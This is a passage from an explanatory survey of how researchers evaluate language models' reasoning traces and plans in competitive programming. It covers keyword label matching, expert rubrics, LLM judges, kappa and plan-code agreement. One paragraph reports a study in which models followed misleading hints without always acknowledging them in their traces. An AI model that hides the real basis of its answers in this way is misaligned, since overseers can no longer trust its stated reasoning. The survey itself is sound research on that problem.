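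A trace may also name algorithms that the submitted program doesn't use without the model having made a mistake, since good programmers compare methods before they choose one. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found that the most common pattern in reasoning models' coding traces includes a comparison of alternative solutions. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 often writes a slow brute-force program and checks its optimised program against it. An early version of o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, in the 99.8th percentile. Counting algorithm names would penalise o3 for this check, which makes its programs more reliable.

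It is unclear how much this matters in Xu and colleagues' data. Brute force is the method a model would most naturally mention in order to reject, yet the phrase "brute force" appears only 108 times in GPT-4.1's traces for the C/C++ problems and 29 times in Qwen3-32B's. An exact search may have missed the hyphenated form "brute-force". Even so, rejected brute-force plans can explain only a small part of GPT-4.1's 1,114 traces with an error. The problem should be more serious in the long traces of reasoning models, which have more room for abandoned ideas.

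### Labels that are also ordinary words

The researchers' choice of search words may better explain many of the errors. Their tables of word counts include "string", "sort" and "similar". "Similar" seems to be a fragment of the Codeforces label "dfs and similar", which covers depth-first search and related ways of exploring a graph. GPT-4.1 used the word 392 times in its C/C++ reasoning. Xu and colleagues do not explain how each word affects the match and error rates, but if "similar" counts towards that label, a phrase such as "the second case is similar" would count as an error on most problems.

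"Implementation" causes the same problem on a larger scale, because models also use the word as a heading or in phrases like "an efficient implementation". GPT-4.1 used it 1,006 times in C/C++ and Gemini 2.0 Flash 58 times, a difference that may reflect how the two models lay out explanations more than how they analyse problems. When the models received a human solution, GPT-4.1's count fell to 157 and its match and error rates fell, while Gemma's count rose from 52 to 216 and both of its rates rose. The word's frequency cannot fully explain these changes in the rates, because Llama 4 Maverick used it less often with a human solution and its match rate still rose.

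The DeepSeek model wrote "math" 89 times in its Python reasoning and Gemma wrote it 44 times, but neither wrote it in C/C++. The likely reason is that Python has a library called math, which programmers name when they need a square root. A mention of the library would then look like a reference to the "math" label.

"Greedy" is less common but can mislead in the same way. The word may refer to a greedy character in the problem's story, appear in a warning that "being greedy fails here", or loosely describe any step that takes the largest item. Someone has to read the sentence to tell these uses apart from a reference to a greedy algorithm. A model can also match labels that describe the input, such as "trees", "strings" and "games", by repeating the problem statement.

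Some labels are almost impossible to match. Of Xu and colleagues' problems, 350 are labelled "constructive algorithms", which means building an object that meets given conditions. The six models used that phrase once in total, across both languages and both conditions. The label "number theory" applies to 184 problems, and GPT-4.1 used the term four times in C/C++. A model can find a divisibility argument and explain it well without calling it number theory.

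Synonyms cause further misses. "Dsu", or disjoint-set union, is the same structure as "union-find", and a trace may contain "memoised recursion" where the label is "dp". A list of synonyms cannot settle cases like the binary-search method, which some sources call greedy and others call dynamic programming.

### Better evidence on whether models choose the right algorithm

Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that overlap with labels is an indirect indicator, which they used in place of pass rates. They did test programs for three problems. The six models produced correct programs in 7 of 18 cases when given only the description, and in 10 of 18 when given a correct human program to revise. The second figure is surprising, since returning the human program unchanged would have passed every time. Three problems are too few to compare with the label counts, but they show that a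 trace can follow a correct solution and still end in an incorrect program.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, gives stronger evidence that models of that period struggled to choose algorithms. Its annotators classified what went wrong in failed submissions on 125 problems, so the evidence does not depend on whether anyone used the word "greedy". OpenAI's o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than human contestants, and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. This supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion for a different model.

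Pass rates by label are another alternative, but they don't isolate the choice of algorithm, because a failed program may implement the wrong algorithm or contain a bug in the right one. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* reports pass rates of 13% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard graph problems, and 0% and 27% on hard binary-search problems. The groups also seem to be small, since all the percentages fit 15 problems per group. At that size, the difference on hard binary-search problems is four problems.

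### Repairing the method

Counting algorithm names could still give useful information if the vocabulary and the comparison were better. The vocabulary should include synonyms and exclude labels that describe the input or the amount of work. Researchers should also report the share of traces that contain no algorithm name, so that these are not confused with traces that contain a wrong one. To compare languages, they should use traces from the same set of problems for each language.

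To estimate how many matches occur by chance, a researcher can score each trace against the labels of another problem, picked at random from the same difficulty band. This keeps the model's vocabulary, its verbosity and the popularity of each label the same, and removes only the connection between the trace and its problem. If GPT-4.1 matched 38% of its own problems and 35% of randomly paired ones, most of its matches would be no evidence of how it analysed the problem. The names would carry real information if the rate for random pairs were 10%. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison.

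A baseline does not correct for methods that the trace mentions but rejects. To exclude them, someone has to label only the method that the trace finally adopts and compare it with the full set of acceptable methods. Hadhoud and colleagues' expert rubric for plans, for example, counts a different but valid algorithm as correct. In the sample trace, the label would be dynamic programming, and the mention of brute force would not be counted.

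An LLM judge can do this labelling on a large scale, but it may measure something different from a keyword search. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared the two on 10,276 traces in which a model had changed its answer to follow a misleading hint. A set of 38 keyword patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of traces. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%. A keyword search followed by a panel of three other models judging the remaining traces gave 82.6%.

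The keyword and Claude figures differed much more for some types of hint than they did overall. For hints that invoked another person's opinion, such as a professor's suggestion, the keywords gave 96.8% and Claude gave 53.9%, because a model often mentioned the suggestion without treating it as a reason. For hints placed in the question's metadata, Claude's figure was higher, at 69.9% against 59.8%. Young's traces are about hints on multiple-choice questions, not algorithms, but the distinction between mentioning something and relying on it applies directly, since a trace can name brute force in order to reject it.

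Researchers usually measure how far two labellers agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of traces on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels independently in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For hints about someone's opinion, Young found that Claude and the combined method agreed on 56.5% of traces. The combined method labelled 97.3% of traces "yes" and Claude labelled 53.9% "yes", so chance would produce agreement on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 53.7%. Kappa is therefore about 0.06.

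Human checks are necessary, but they are an imperfect reference. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts independently read the same 50 traces and identified the main heuristic in each, such as how often a variable appears. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.37. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed slightly better with each expert, at 0.45 and 0.48, than the experts did with each other. The model was therefore about as reliable a judge as a person on that task, which is a modest standard. Standard algorithms are more clearly defined than these heuristics, so agreement on contest problems could well be higher.

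Narrower questions may be easier to answer consistently. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), annotators decide only whether a trace changes its approach. For example, a trace that starts by factoring numbers into primes and then switches to Euclid's algorithm, a faster way to find a common divisor, counts as a change, while one that uses a single approach to a pair of equations does not. For contest problems, an annotator could mark where the last change occurs and then name the method that follows it. Two people should do this independently on a random sample, with the labels hidden so that a tag such as "dp" does not influence their reading. With 100 traces, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a badly flawed keyword count but too large to separate two models with similar rates.

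## Comparing the model's plan with the official solution

Match and error rates measure which algorithms are named in a text, but not whether the method described would solve the problem. Checking that requires reading the whole plan and comparing it with a correct one. In January 2026, Hadhoud and colleagues asked models to write an editorial before writing the program. An expert graded some of these editorials against the official ones, and the researchers measured how much each kind of editorial helped models solve the problems.

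### Solving problems with and without an editorial

The study uses 83 problems, each with an official editorial and the full set of official tests. The problems come from three midterm contests in a programming course at the National University of Singapore and four regional contests of the ICPC, a worldwide competition for university teams. None appears on a major contest site such as Codeforces, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training.

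Each of 19 models attempted every problem once in each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the problem. In the second, it wrote an editorial without code and then received the problem again with that editorial. In the third, it received the problem with the official editorial. Every prompt with an editorial also included an instruction to follow it exactly. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems that a model's first program solved, as an average over all 19 models and individually for six of them.

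| Model | Problem only | Own editorial | Official editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 51.8 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0 | 31.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 48.2 |

An official editorial raised the average share of problems solved by 14.5 percentage points, or about 12 problems. A model's own editorial made no difference on average, but the effect varied widely between models. With their own editorials, DeepSeek-R1 solved 14 more problems, GPT-5 solved one more, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 8 fewer. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a flawed editorial can commit a model to a bad method, which is plausible because the instructions tell the model to follow the editorial exactly.

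They attribute the gap between the second and third conditions to problem solving, meaning the search for an algorithm that is correct and fast enough. They attribute the failures that remain with an official editorial to implementation. Many failures remain on the hardest third of the problems, where official editorials raised the average only from 8.0% to 16.5%.

The second attribution is less certain than the first, because problem setters write editorials for experienced contestants and leave steps out. One official editorial gives only "Exercise" as the proof of its main lemma, and another leaves the fastest solution to the reader. A model that cannot fill such a gap has failed at problem solving rather than coding. The failures also include 91 runs, out of 4,731, in which the model returned no C++ code, sometimes declining the problem as too hard.

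Better prompting can also recover some of the failures. Hadhoud's 2026 master's thesis describes a system that turns an editorial into a program using separate prompts for planning, criticism, coding and debugging. Tuning those prompts automatically raised a 20-billion-parameter model's score from 47.0% to 59.0%. The 47.0% equals GPT-OSS-20B's score with official editorials in the original study.

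### An expert's verdict on 22 plans

For a closer look, an expert graded the editorials that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 had written for the 11 problems of one contest, the course's 2025 midterm. The expert had won a medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and competed in the ICPC World Finals, and did not know which model had written which editorial. The rubric has three parts:

- **Understanding.** Does the plan get a crucial detail of the problem wrong, leave one out or add something misleading?
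- **Description.** Which algorithm labels fit the plan, and which fit the official editorial? The expert also summarises each in about 40 words.
- **Correctness.** Would the method solve every valid input within the time and memory limits? If so, is it the official method or a different one? If not, what is wrong with it, and how much would have to change?

The expert judged 15 of the 22 plans correct. Of the seven incorrect plans, five used a method that could not solve the problem, and two had a sound idea that was too slow. Only one of the 22 plans got crucial details of the problem wrong, because DeepSeek-R1 had added a condition that the problem does not contain.

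Of the 15 correct plans, 12 led to accepted programs, two to programs that ran out of time and one to a program that crashed. None of the 7 incorrect plans led to an accepted program. If the 22 results were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Each problem appears twice, so the results are not fully independent, but the link between a correct plan and an accepted program is still hard to doubt. The strength of the link is less certain, because zero passes out of seven is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about a third for incorrect plans.

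### Why matching labels are a weak sign of correctness

The plan's labels agreed with the official editorial's on 6 of 11 problems for DeepSeek-R1 and on 7 of 11 for GPT-5. Combining the labels with the expert's verdicts on each plan gives these counts:

| | Plan correct | Plan incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Labels match | 11 | 2 |
| Labels differ | 4 | 5 |

Matching labels seem to give some information about whether a plan is correct, although chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. But treating every plan with matching labels as correct and every plan with differing labels as incorrect would give the wrong answer for 6 of the 22.

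GPT-5's plan for the problem Dependency Flood has the right labels but is incorrect. In the problem, a university requires students to take some courses before others, and everyone must be able to finish in K semesters. New rules of the form "u before v" arrive one at a time, and the program must accept each rule unless it would create a chain of more than K courses.

The official solution stores two numbers for each course. One, f, counts the steps in the longest chain that leads to the course, and the other, b, counts the steps in the longest chain that starts from it. A rule "u before v" joins the longest chain into u to the longest chain out of v, so the program accepts it only if

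f(u) + 1 + b(v) < K

After accepting a rule, the program updates both numbers by graph traversal, following the links from course to course. GPT-5's plan also uses graph traversal but tracks only the chains that lead to a course.

The first example in the problem statement shows what goes wrong. There are two semesters, and course 1 must come before course 2. The program should reject "2 before 3", because courses 1, 2 and 3 would need three semesters, and then accept "3 before 4". The next request is "1 before 3". No course leads to course 1, so f(1) = 0, and a program that looked only at f would accept the rule. But course 3 already leads to course 4, so b(3) = 1. This makes f(1) + 1 + b(3) = 2, which is not less than K, so the program has to reject the rule.

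The expert gave this plan the same labels as the official editorial and thought it needed only minor edits, but the resulting program printed a wrong answer.

The problem Hungry Piplups shows how much a valid plan can differ from the official solution. Each day, one animal swims to a numbered iceberg. If that iceberg is occupied, the animal moves on to the next free one. The task is to answer queries for the X-th free iceberg, counting only the arrivals between two given days. The record can cover a million days, and there can be 5,000 queries and corrections, but the animals head only for icebergs 1 to 500.

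The official solution uses a segment tree, in which each node summarises a block of days. Here the summary is a list of the runs of occupied icebergs, and the program answers a query by merging the summaries of the blocks it needs. GPT-5's plan instead keeps a sorted set of days for each iceberg, recording when an animal headed there. To answer a query, it counts the relevant arrivals at each iceberg and then goes along the icebergs once, carrying forward the animals that have not found a place. For example, suppose that two animals head for iceberg 1 and one for iceberg 2:

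| Iceberg | Heading there | Waiting for a place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Occupied, one animal moves on |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Occupied, one animal moves on |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Occupied |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Free |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Free |

The second free iceberg is number 5. The method works because the animals' order of arrival does not affect which icebergs end up occupied. Its running time per query grows at the same rate as the official solution's, and GPT-5's program passed. DeepSeek-R1's plan was to simulate the story directly, which can take a million steps per query, and its program exceeded the time limit.

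The official labels for this problem are "segment tree", "binary search" and "greedy". GPT-5's text contains only "greedy", so a keyword search would miss the other two. The expert still gave the plan all three labels, calling it "segment-tree like", and recorded it as the official method. A stricter reader might have chosen different labels and a different method, so even the count of 7 matches out of 11 depends on one person's judgement.

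On a third problem, Jaunt Through the Garden, the labels are misleading for both models. DeepSeek-R1's plan is wrong, although its label, "dynamic programming", matches the official one exactly. GPT-5's plan is labelled both "dynamic programming" and "number theory", which counts as a mismatch, but it correctly gives the linear-time solution that the official editorial left as an exercise.

### How well an LLM judge agrees with the expert

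The 19 models wrote 1,577 editorials, and an expert may need hours to apply the rubric, so Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade them all. They gave it the problem, the official editorial and the same rubric. Gemini 3 Pro was not one of the 19 models, so it was not grading its own answers, which LLM judges tend to favour according to research reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025). The same paper describes an earlier judge of code whose scores correlated only weakly to moderately with test results, depending partly on whether it was given a reference solution.

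On the 22 plans that the expert had graded, the judge gave the same verdict on correctness 18 times. The published agreement figures fit only one set of counts:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: correct | 12 | 3 |
| Expert: incorrect | 1 | 6 |

The judge and the expert agreed on whether a plan was correct for 81.8% of the 22 plans. The expert called 15 plans correct and the judge called 13 correct, so they would agree on about 53.3% by chance (15/22 × 13/22 + 7/22 × 9/22). Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore (0.818 − 0.533) / (1 − 0.533), or about 0.611. For the severity of the errors, kappa was only 0.152, because they agreed on 3 of the 7 incorrect plans and would have agreed on about a third by chance.

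Kappa can also reveal a failure that raw agreement doesn't show. The judge and the expert agreed for 20 of 22 plans on whether the plan gets a crucial detail of the problem wrong, yet kappa was slightly below zero. Each had flagged one plan, but not the same one, so the judge missed the only serious misreading that the expert found. Hadhoud and colleagues note that kappa is unstable when nearly all answers are the same, and they don't rely on this part of the judge's output.

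Even the result for correctness is imprecise, because with 22 plans the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.95. Someone who called every plan correct would have agreed with the expert on 15 plans, and someone who went by the expert's own labels would have agreed on 16. The judge agreed on 18, only two or three more.

With only one annotator, it is also unknown how often two experts would agree. The judge disagreed with the annotator on four plans. If a second expert would also have disagreed on four, the judge is as reliable as a person, but if two experts would always agree, the judge's four disagreements are probably errors. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reduced this uncertainty for its algorithm labels by having several annotators agree on them through a blind procedure.

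The 22 plans also come from one contest and two strong models, but the judge then graded plans from 17 other models, some much weaker. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) cites evidence that LLM judges' agreement with people varies widely from task to task. The judge's verdicts are therefore better for detecting large differences between models than for ranking models with similar scores.

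For each of 19 models, Hadhoud and colleagues calculated how strongly the judge's verdict on a plan correlated with whether the program passed. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.79, and all were statistically significant. When they replaced the verdict with an exact match between the plan's labels and the official ones, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.42, and 10 were significant. The judge did not see the programs or their results, so its verdicts on correctness must contain information that the labels lack.

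### Giving one model's plan to another

Giving a plan to a different model is another way to find out how much the plan contains. If a weaker model solves more problems with the plan, the plan must contain something useful that the weaker model did not produce by itself. Hadhoud and colleagues gave editorials by five strong models to three other models, which wrote the programs. Every combination did at least as well as the coding model had done with its own editorial, and many did much better. Some of the larger coding models scored higher with another model's editorial than with the official one.

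In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment with newer models. A planning model wrote three plans for each problem, and every coding model received the same three. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 contest-style problems in Python.

| Coding model | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
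|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Qwen3-4B gained almost nothing from its own plans, but its score doubled with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. This improvement closed about 60% of the gap between Qwen3-4B working alone and GPT-5.6-Sol working from its own plans. The percentage is almost the same on the second benchmark, Code2Bench, which consists of 217 shorter tasks based on recent real code. Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, gained much less on LiveCodeBench, so the value of a plan also depends on which model implements it.

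Wang and colleagues found no general advantage in giving a model its own plans. In 27 of 44 comparisons, the coding model did at least as well with another model's plan as with its own. Compatibility between the two models may still matter in specialised work. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), which tested programs for graphics chips, also found that strong models' plans helped weaker models, but the gains were larger when both models came from the same family.

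Only one pairing of two small models solved a problem that asks for a total over all subsequences of up to k elements. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the numbers and count how many subsequences have each number as their smallest or largest element. Ministral-3-8B turned this plan into a correct program, although its own plan, which used dynamic programming, failed. Qwen3-8B could not write a correct program from its plan, so judging the plan by Qwen3-8B's own program would have made the plan look useless.

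Some of a plan's benefit may come from help with coding. Wang and colleagues asked for "implementation-ready" plans that specify data structures and the order of operations, though they ruled out code and pseudocode. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tested the effects of strategy and details separately on mathematical problems. One model wrote plans for a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Altering the numbers in the plans lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while replacing the strategy with a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 16.3. Random text in place of a plan raised accuracy by 2.6 points, about a quarter of the gain from a real plan, so studies of this kind need a random-text control.

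Plans can also do harm for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In *Review Beats Planning* (2026), a coding model given another model's plan failed 15 tasks that it had solved alone. In the most common failure, the plan suggested a library and the coding model used it without importing it. Letting the planning model review the finished program instead worked much better.

### Plans written on request

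All these studies grade or transfer a plan that a model wrote on request, rather than the trace it produces while solving a problem. Hadhoud and colleagues asked for an editorial teaching a reader how to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking modes where they could, and asked the models to leave out uncertainty, self-correction and discarded approaches. They distinguish such a plan from the reasoning process that leads to it, which may include all three.

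Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also write a trace before the editorial, and the expert did not grade that trace. A correct editorial therefore shows that a model can state a correct method when asked. The trace may have reached that method by a different argument, and the model might have chosen another method if it had written the program directly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 24 problems directly and 38 after writing an editorial, which suggests that asking for an editorial affects the outcome. The outcome changed on at least 14 problems, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

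A closer test would be to use the expert's rubric to grade the final method in each trace from the problem-only condition. This is possible for DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, but not for GPT-5, because OpenAI does not release its raw traces.

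## Checking the program against the reasoning before it

A trace can contain a correct plan while the program below it does something else. Grading the plan, as Hadhoud and colleagues' expert did, does not reveal this. Neither does running the tests, because a program can pass with a method that appears nowhere in the trace. Researchers therefore need to measure plan-code agreement separately. A researcher identifies the method chosen in the trace, identifies the program's method without looking at the trace, and compares the two.

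### Finding the method in the trace

The annotator should record the method that the trace ends up using, which is usually easiest to find by reading backwards from the end. The entry should say what the method stores and how it uses that information, since the name "dynamic programming" fits both of the correct methods in the running example. If the trace is never that specific, the entry should be "undetermined".

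Someone who read only the beginning of a trace would often identify the wrong method. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* sorted the contents of 1,150 traces by five open models into 15 kinds of action. Models often compared methods before writing any code, and many reconsidered their choice after drafting code in the trace. QwQ-32B, for instance, kept weighing libraries for signing XML documents. Each step appeared in more than 80% of the traces by QwQ-32B and the three Qwen3 models, but in fewer than half of those by DeepSeek-R1-7B, which tended to work straight through from plan to answer.

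The tasks were functions from real software projects, and the prompts often left out the surrounding code, so the models had many reasons to change method. Contest problems state everything needed to solve them, so models may change method less often on them.

### Finding the method in the program

A second annotator, who has not seen the trace, should read the program. Removing the comments first helps, because a double loop can have the comment "binary search" above it. The annotator can still miss how much work a short piece of code involves. In Python, one short expression checks whether a number is in a list, but the computer may have to scan the whole list.

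Timing the program on growing inputs can catch this. Let T(n) be the time the program takes on n numbers. If T(n) grows in proportion to nᵏ, doubling n multiplies the time by 2ᵏ, so

k = log₂(T(2n) / T(n))

The quadratic program's time roughly quadruples, which gives k = 2. For a program that takes n log n steps, the ratio is

T(2n) / T(n) = 2(1 + 1/log₂ n)

or slightly more than 2. The table shows the expected step counts for the two methods in the running example.

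| n | Double loop | Growth | Binary search | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | | 133,000 | |
| 20,000 | 200 million | 4.0 times | 286,000 | 2.15 times |
| 40,000 | 800 million | 4.0 times | 612,000 | 2.14 times |

At 400 million steps per second, the double loop takes about 0.1, 0.5 and 2 seconds, which is easy to measure. The binary-search program takes less than 2 milliseconds even for 40,000 numbers, so startup time can hide the growth in its running time. Measuring that growth requires lists of a million numbers or more.

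The order of the numbers also affects the running time. Suppose a trace specifies binary search, but the program scans from the left to find the right entry in its record of the smallest ending for each length. On a decreasing list, the record never has more than one entry, so the scan is instant and doubling the list's length only doubles the time. On an increasing list, the record grows with every number, and doubling the length quadruples the time. The researcher should time the program on several kinds of list and use the worst result.

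Timing cannot distinguish two methods whose running times grow at the same rate, such as binary search and the tree lookup. It also can't reliably separate them from the faulty greedy rule, whose time exactly doubles. A small test, such as the list 4, 9, 5, 7, 2, 6, exposes the greedy rule. Telling the other two apart requires reading the code or comparing the values the programs store as they run.

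### Comparing the two

The verdict should not depend on whether the program is correct, because a program that faithfully implements a bad plan still agrees with the plan, as the fourth row shows.

| Method the trace settles on | Method in the program | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search on smallest endings | The same | Yes |
| Binary search on smallest endings | Double loop | No, even if the program passes |
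| Binary search on smallest endings | Smallest endings, scanned from the left | Partial |
| Take every larger number | The same | Yes, although the answer is wrong |
| "Dynamic programming", with no details | Double loop | Undetermined |

Details that the program adds to the trace's plan don't count as disagreement. An example is returning 0 for an empty list when the trace never mentions empty lists.

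Agreement also doesn't show that the trace influenced the program, which the model may have memorised. Testing for that influence requires editing the trace.

### Traces that are hard to label

Some traces contain several methods without a clear choice between them. If a trace ends with the conclusion that either the tree lookup or binary search would be fast enough, the annotator can record both and accept a program that uses either. The results should list these traces separately, because a program is more likely to match when either of two methods counts.

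Other traces contain repeated redesign that never reaches a conclusion. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) converted 3,376 traces by two DeepSeek models, from four kinds of coding task, into sequences of actions such as designing a solution, writing code and verifying it. In code generation, design usually came before implementation. Three language models judged whether each trace was valid, and people settled the uncertain cases. Such redesign was typical of the 924 traces judged invalid. This link is partly a matter of definition, since the judges were supposed to call a trace valid only if it progressed coherently towards the solution.

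A researcher who drops every undetermined trace is probably dropping some of the worst reasoning. Suppose that out of 200 traces, 135 agree with their programs, 15 disagree and 50 are undetermined. Agreement is 90% among the traces with a clear method. Across all 200, it could be anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5%, depending on how many of the 50 undetermined traces agree with their programs. The results should include both the 90% figure and this range.

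A late change of method is easier to handle, provided that the annotator reads to the end of the trace. The model might work through the quadratic recurrence, draft the double loop, find that n can be 200,000 and switch to binary search in the last few lines. The annotator should record binary search, even though most of the trace is about the quadratic method. If the model then submits the double loop from its draft, the program does not match the trace.

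*A Study on Thinking Patterns* found that code drafted in a trace sometimes differs from the code in the final answer. Some of the differences were harmless, because the prompt asked for code only and the models left out explanations they had drafted. Comparing methods instead of text avoids counting these omissions as disagreements. The study also describes a trace in which Qwen3-1.7B submitted code after generating a warning that it might not handle every case, so the program matches its trace, including the flaw the trace describes.

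The comparison is hardest when a provider shows only a summary of the trace, or nothing at all. A summary may leave out the late switch to binary search, so the program would seem to contradict a trace that it follows. It may also describe only the final method and leave out the confusion before it. Either way, the researcher is measuring how well the program matches the summary. *A Study on Thinking Patterns* excluded OpenAI's o-series models because their traces are not public. Studies that include these models have to grade some other text, which is usually closer to an explanation written for a reader.

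### What human raters have found

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a check close to the procedure above. They wanted examples of good and bad reasoning about contest-style problems, so they had a Qwen coding model write 50 attempts per problem, each with reasoning and a program. GPT-4o then judged separately whether the reasoning contained a serious logical flaw and whether the program implemented the plan. Fan and colleagues discarded the attempts whose program did not implement the plan. Two of the researchers independently checked the remaining attempts on both questions, with a kappa of 0.769 (substantial agreement).

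They kept the questions apart because test results don't reliably show whether the reasoning was sound. A program can fail because of a missing import despite a good plan, or pass by luck despite a flawed one. But the human check covered only the attempts that GPT-4o had kept, so it doesn't show how many of the discarded programs really departed from their plans.

*Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared the quality of the reasoning with the test results. It used 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects, and 111 feature requests from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. Human annotators judged whether the reasoning was correct.

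| | Program passed | Program failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Reasoning faulty | 25 | 757 | 782 |
| Total | 210 | 813 | 1,023 |

The reasoning was faulty in 76% of all pairs and in 12% of the pairs whose program passed. Of the 241 correct traces, 56 (23%) were followed by a failing program, although the paper's text gives 18.5%. This rate was much higher on SWE-bench (44 of 59, or 75%) than on CoderEval (12 of 182, or 7%).

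Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do not strictly follow their own steps when they write code. This is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. A feature request can require changes to several files, and a short correct plan leaves many details open, so the program may follow every step and still get one of those details wrong.

Faulty reasoning doesn't imply that the program disagrees with it, either. Zhang and colleagues trace 54% of the faults to the task description, which was unclear or left out necessary information. In one task, the function had to check whether a module was available, but the prompt never named the module. The model used a placeholder name and the program failed. The annotators counted the reasoning as faulty, but the problem was the missing name, not a departure from the plan.

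In another of their examples, the plan is worded too ambiguously to judge whether the program agrees with it. The task was to remove "trailing" path separators, the slashes at the end of a file path. The plan in the trace was to remove "the trailing OS separator". When a path ended in several separators, the program removed them all, but the tests required it to remove only one. Both behaviours fit the plan's wording.

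The annotators may also have relied on the test results. They had the error messages and a reference solution when they analysed the failed programs. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they marked the reasoning as correct for all 70 programs that passed and as faulty for all 160 that failed. This perfect match is surprising because the other two models produced 37 mismatches on the same tasks.

The model that writes the code may also matter. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* that smaller models have more trouble than larger ones turning the same kind of structured plan into code.

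Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, looked for faults in the reasoning itself. They gave six reasoning models 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python tasks that require several libraries. Twenty-one graduate students, three per task, judged whether each step was necessary, whether it followed from the steps before it, and whether the reasoning covered everything the task required. Xue and colleagues then sorted the faults into a taxonomy. A trace could have faults of more than one type.

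| Type of fault | Share of 600 traces | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 44.5% | Ignoring unusual inputs (32.2%), missing a requirement, stopping partway |
| Efficiency | 33.5% | Repetition (23.3%), overthinking |
| Logic | 7.5% | Gaps between steps, steps in the wrong order, misread requirements, claim-implementation mismatch |

In a claim-implementation mismatch, the approach stated in the trace differs from the one carried out in later steps. Checking for one mostly means comparing parts of the trace with each other, rather than comparing the plan with the program. The files that Xue and colleagues prepared for the raters contained the task and each model's reasoning, so a rater would have had no program to check.

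The published example doesn't quite fit the definition either. The task was to mark shared values on a chart with values on the vertical axis, but the plan in the trace used vertical lines instead of horizontal ones. That is a mistake about the chart, and the rest of the trace is consistent with it. The category must be small in any case, since only 45 of the 600 traces had a logic fault of any type.

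Xue and colleagues infer that the logical flow between steps is not these models' main weakness. Their results support this for the text that the raters saw. But they had asked every model to write its reasoning as numbered steps, including DeepSeek-R1, whose raw trace was available. The models averaged about six steps per task, which left them little room to contradict themselves, even if a longer trace before those steps was inconsistent.

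### How well automatic graders do

Xue and colleagues' raters needed 12 to 15 minutes per task, so a researcher with thousands of traces will want a language model to rate them instead. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRQ-Bench, which tests how well automatic graders judge reasoning about code. Experts labelled its 732 traces as correct or faulty. Of these, 341 come from writing code, 139 from summarising it and 252 from deciding whether it contains a bug.

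The evaluation covered three existing graders, ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE, all designed for general reasoning such as arithmetic and common-sense questions. A score in the upper half of a grader's scale counted as approval. The graders made 1,069 misjudgements, of which 709 were missed errors (approving faulty reasoning) and 360 were false alarms (rejecting correct reasoning).

If each grader scored every trace once, there were 1,128 verdicts on faulty traces and 1,068 on correct ones. These totals would mean that the graders approved 63% of the faulty traces and 66% of the correct ones, so their approval barely distinguished correct traces from faulty ones.

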